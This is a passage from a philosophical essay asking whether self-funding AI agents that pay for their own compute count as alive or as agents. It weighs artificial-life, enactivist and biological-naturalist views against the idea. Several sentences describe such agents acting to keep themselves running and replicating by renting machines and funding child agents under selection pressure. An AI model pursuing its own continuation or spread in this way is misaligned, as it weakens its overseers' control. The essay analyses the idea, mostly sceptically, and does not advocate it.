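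If a customer asks for 10 summaries without a list, ten summaries with lists remain in the prompt, so the agent goes back to its usual format afterwards. If the customer orders 11, only nine remain. The next summary then has no list either, and after nine such summaries, none with a list remain in the prompt. The pattern lasts only because the agent keeps repeating it, and nobody had to write a rule to make it fade. A self-funding agent can therefore have something like a habit in Egbert and Barandiaran's sense.

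That supports the analogy with metabolism only weakly. If the agent runs out of money and stops for a month, the last 20 summaries stay in the database, and the habit resumes with the next job. Pausing the robot's simulation would likewise preserve its nodes. Bankruptcy interrupts the habit without threatening it the way different work does. A shortage of money could still destroy the habit indirectly, if the harness switched to a cheaper model that didn't pick up the format. Even then, money would only allow the repetition that maintains the habit to continue, and an agent on a sponsor's account could have the same habit.

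### Life in any medium

A bolder reply is that the agent doesn't need a substitute for metabolism, because life never depended on chemistry. Langton presented artificial life as the study of "life-as-it-could-be", of which life on Earth is one example. In his view, a computer creature's parts are artificial, but if they interact in the right way, the resulting life is genuine. Similarly, a whirlpool in oil is as real as one in water, because "whirlpool" refers to a way of moving.

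Ray tried to produce such life with Tierra, his world of competing strings of code. He began with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Tierra introduced random errors, so the copies varied. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, roughly oldest first. Parasites that Ray had not written soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions and no copying code, so they used their neighbours'. Ray treated processor time as the creatures' energy and memory as their material, and took self-replication and open-ended evolution to be enough for life.

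This standard is promising for the makers of self-funding agents because it doesn't require repair or the turnover of parts. According to Conway Research, a successful Automaton can also replicate. It rents a new machine, puts money in the child's wallet, writes the child's opening instruction and lets it run. The harness copies the constitution to every child and tracks the family tree, and Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to decide which lineages survive. If parents wrote varied instructions, and the agents with better ones earned more and had more children, the population would evolve. Conway Research describes this mechanism but gives no example of a lineage that has lasted.

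However, earning plays a small part in Ray's standard. Tierra gives its creatures free processor time, and they evolve anyway because memory is limited. A population of agents with a rich sponsor could also replicate and evolve, provided the sponsor limited their number. So if Ray is right, some agents might be alive, but not because they pay for compute, since payment would be only one of several ways to create a shortage.

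Langton's more general claim doesn't specify which organization matters. If a loop of earning and spending is enough, the agent has it, but so does any ordinary business, such as a bakery. If the organization of a cell is required, being software doesn't rule the agent out, but buying inference doesn't give it that organization.

In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018), the philosopher Anne Sophie Meincke defends the more modest position that agency, the capacity to act by norms of one's own, might be possible without life. Her opponents hold that agency arises from the way organisms maintain themselves, and some conclude that robots can't be agents because they have no metabolism. Meincke agrees that this criticism brings out important differences between organisms and existing robots, but calls it "too strong". She finds no empirical or conceptual justification for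 inferring what agency could be from agency as we know it.

Every undisputed agent so far metabolises, but this is weak evidence that agency requires metabolism. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one example than to millions of independent ones. They all have DNA too, yet nobody would conclude from this that agency requires DNA.

The conceptual half is more open to challenge. Di Paolo and Jonas argue that a system has norms of its own only if its existence depends on what it does, and metabolism is their main example of such dependence. Meincke's argument is a good reason not to define that dependence as metabolism. But the agent's defender would then have to say what the agent's existence depends on instead. An account balance is not a convincing answer, because somebody's billing policy sets its limit. Habits are a better answer, but the defender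 would again have to explain what the money has to do with them.

### Arguments from living material

Some philosophers and scientists reject the starting assumption of Langton's approach because they think the material of living things matters. Several of their arguments would count against any program on an ordinary computer, regardless of who pays for the compute.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that metabolism depends on how matter behaves at the scale of nanometres. Water molecules constantly batter everything inside a cell, so its parts can't work like tiny levers and pistons. Cells instead create order by biasing random motion. The protein kinesin, for example, carries cargo along a filament in steps of 8 nanometres. Much of the movement of its free end is random, but the splitting of ATP makes a step forward much more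 likely than a step back.

Engineers design chips to do the opposite, keeping voltages far enough apart that random motion almost never turns a 0 into a 1. A program on such a chip could follow a flow chart of the cell's reactions and have the same organization at a coarse scale, but the underlying physical events would be completely different. Defenders of Langton can reply that the coarse scale is the one that matters, as it is for whirlpools. Whoever is right, the argument applies equally to a chess program, a weather forecast and a self-funding agent, because paying for a chip doesn't change how it works.

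In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living creatures, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Three of his arguments have different implications for the agent.

Seth argues that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. A neuron's activity changes its structure, and its structure affects its later activity, so there may be no program to copy from one brain to another. Seth connects this with what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal computation", which can't outlive the particular hardware that does it. The argument applies to all ordinary software, and it applies especially clearly to an agent that buys compute. Such an agent can buy inference from whichever company is cheapest only because its model runs equally well on any suitable machine.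 For Seth, this interchangeability is a sign that the system is unlike a brain, even though it looked a little like Jonas's needful freedom.

Another argument is that a simulation lacks the effects of the real thing. A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, so a simulated brain might not be conscious either. This argument works well against virtual pets whose hunger is a number in a game. It is weaker against the loop of earning and paying, because the agent's payments are real: money leaves the wallet, and a real processor starts or stops as a result. Someone could still say that the agent only simulates caring about the outcome, but that objection concerns the caring rather than the payments.

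Seth also argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and this argument bears most directly on paying. The brain constantly predicts the body's condition, including heartbeat and blood chemistry, and acts to keep it within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from within. An agent that forecasts its balance and cuts its spending does something roughly similar. In an animal, however, the regulation extends to the chemistry of the cells that make the predictions, and those cells die if it fails. The model that forecasts an agent's balance runs on a provider's machines and is unaffected if the forecast is wrong. Seth allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more lifelike, so he hasn't ruled out consciousness in every successor to the present agents.

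Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) comes closest to addressing whether regulating a balance is like staying alive. It criticises the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Very roughly, Friston starts from the fact that anything that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. One can then describe such a thing as avoiding states that are surprising for it, where the surprise of a state s is −ln p(s) and p(s) is its probability.

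An agent's balance fits this description easily. If the balance has been below a dollar on one day in a hundred, a balance in that range has a surprise of 4.6, and a higher one has a surprise of 0.01. A harness that cuts spending when the balance nears a dollar keeps the agent among its usual states. But if the agent goes broke and the records continue for ten years, zero becomes by far its most usual balance, and therefore the least surprising. To avoid this result, someone has to decide beforehand that a stopped agent no longer counts as the same system.

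Nave's objection is more basic than this puzzle about probabilities. She argues that the free energy principle suits things that are already stable but fails to capture what is peculiar to organisms, which have no stable structure to fall back on and must keep rebuilding the parts that regulate them. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees because its switch stays intact without the thermostat maintaining it. Similarly, the agent's harness can control the balance for months because its code persists without the harness doing anything to preserve it. If Nave is right, even perfect control of the balance would not be the sort of activity that keeps an organism alive. A defender of the principle could dispute her reading of it, but would still have to explain why a thermostat isn't alive.

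Her argument doesn't depend on carbon, so in principle a machine that constantly rebuilt its own regulator would satisfy it. The German philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs distinguishes organisms from machines more sharply. According to *Exploring the Transition* (Tamborini 2024), he thinks that machines only simulate life and that their apparent intelligence is a projection of ours. A clock measures time for us, but only the clockmaker knows anything about time. Organisms, by contrast, "tear themselves away" from the conditions of their origin and develop on their own.

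Tamborini objects that Fuchs relies on poor examples, such as Sophia, a talking humanoid robot whose main purpose is publicity. He mentions robots that scientists build to study how animals move, and others that arrive at solutions nobody programmed. The complaint about Fuchs's evidence is fair, although an unplanned solution doesn't by itself show that a robot is alive. An agent that earns its own upkeep still runs on a model that another company trained, under a constitution it can't change, and its creator is entitled to read all its logs, so it may be less independent of its maker than it seems.

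### What enactive writers have made of language models

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran, who helped develop the robot with habits, and Lola Almendros examine ChatGPT and the extensions that make such models behave more like agents. They hold that an agent must produce itself as an individual through its own activity, generate its own norms, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and suggest that ChatGPT is more like a talking library.

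This conclusion carries more weight because it comes from someone who takes habits seriously as a basis for autonomy in robots without a metabolism, so the objection can't only be that a language model has no body chemistry. Part of the objection is that a conversation doesn't change the model, whereas each time the robot moves through its space of states, it changes the nodes that guide its next pass.

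A self-funding agent does somewhat better than a chatbot on the third condition, since its heartbeat runs without waiting for a user and it can write to customers who have never heard of it. But it could do both on a sponsor's money. On the first condition, the memory that the harness keeps gives the agent a small advantage over the bare model, also regardless of who pays. Earning makes the most difference to the second condition, because it gives the agent a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, though that reason may not be its own.

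Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann also take an enactive approach in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that language as people use it is embodied, participatory and precarious, and that language models lack all three. They call it precarious partly because a speaker can give offence, lose an argument or damage a friendship, and has to deal with the consequences.

Neither paper is about agents that pay for their own compute. Other enactive writers may have discussed such agents, but these two arguments need extending a little to cover them. Self-funding most changes Birhane and McGann's point about risk. If a chatbot gives a rude answer, its next conversation starts afresh, while an agent that insults its only regular customer may not be able to afford another conversation. The agent's words therefore affect whether it runs. In Birhane and McGann's sense, these would be consequences for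 the agent only if the agent itself had to live with them, and for most of the time after a bankruptcy, nothing that could do so is running.
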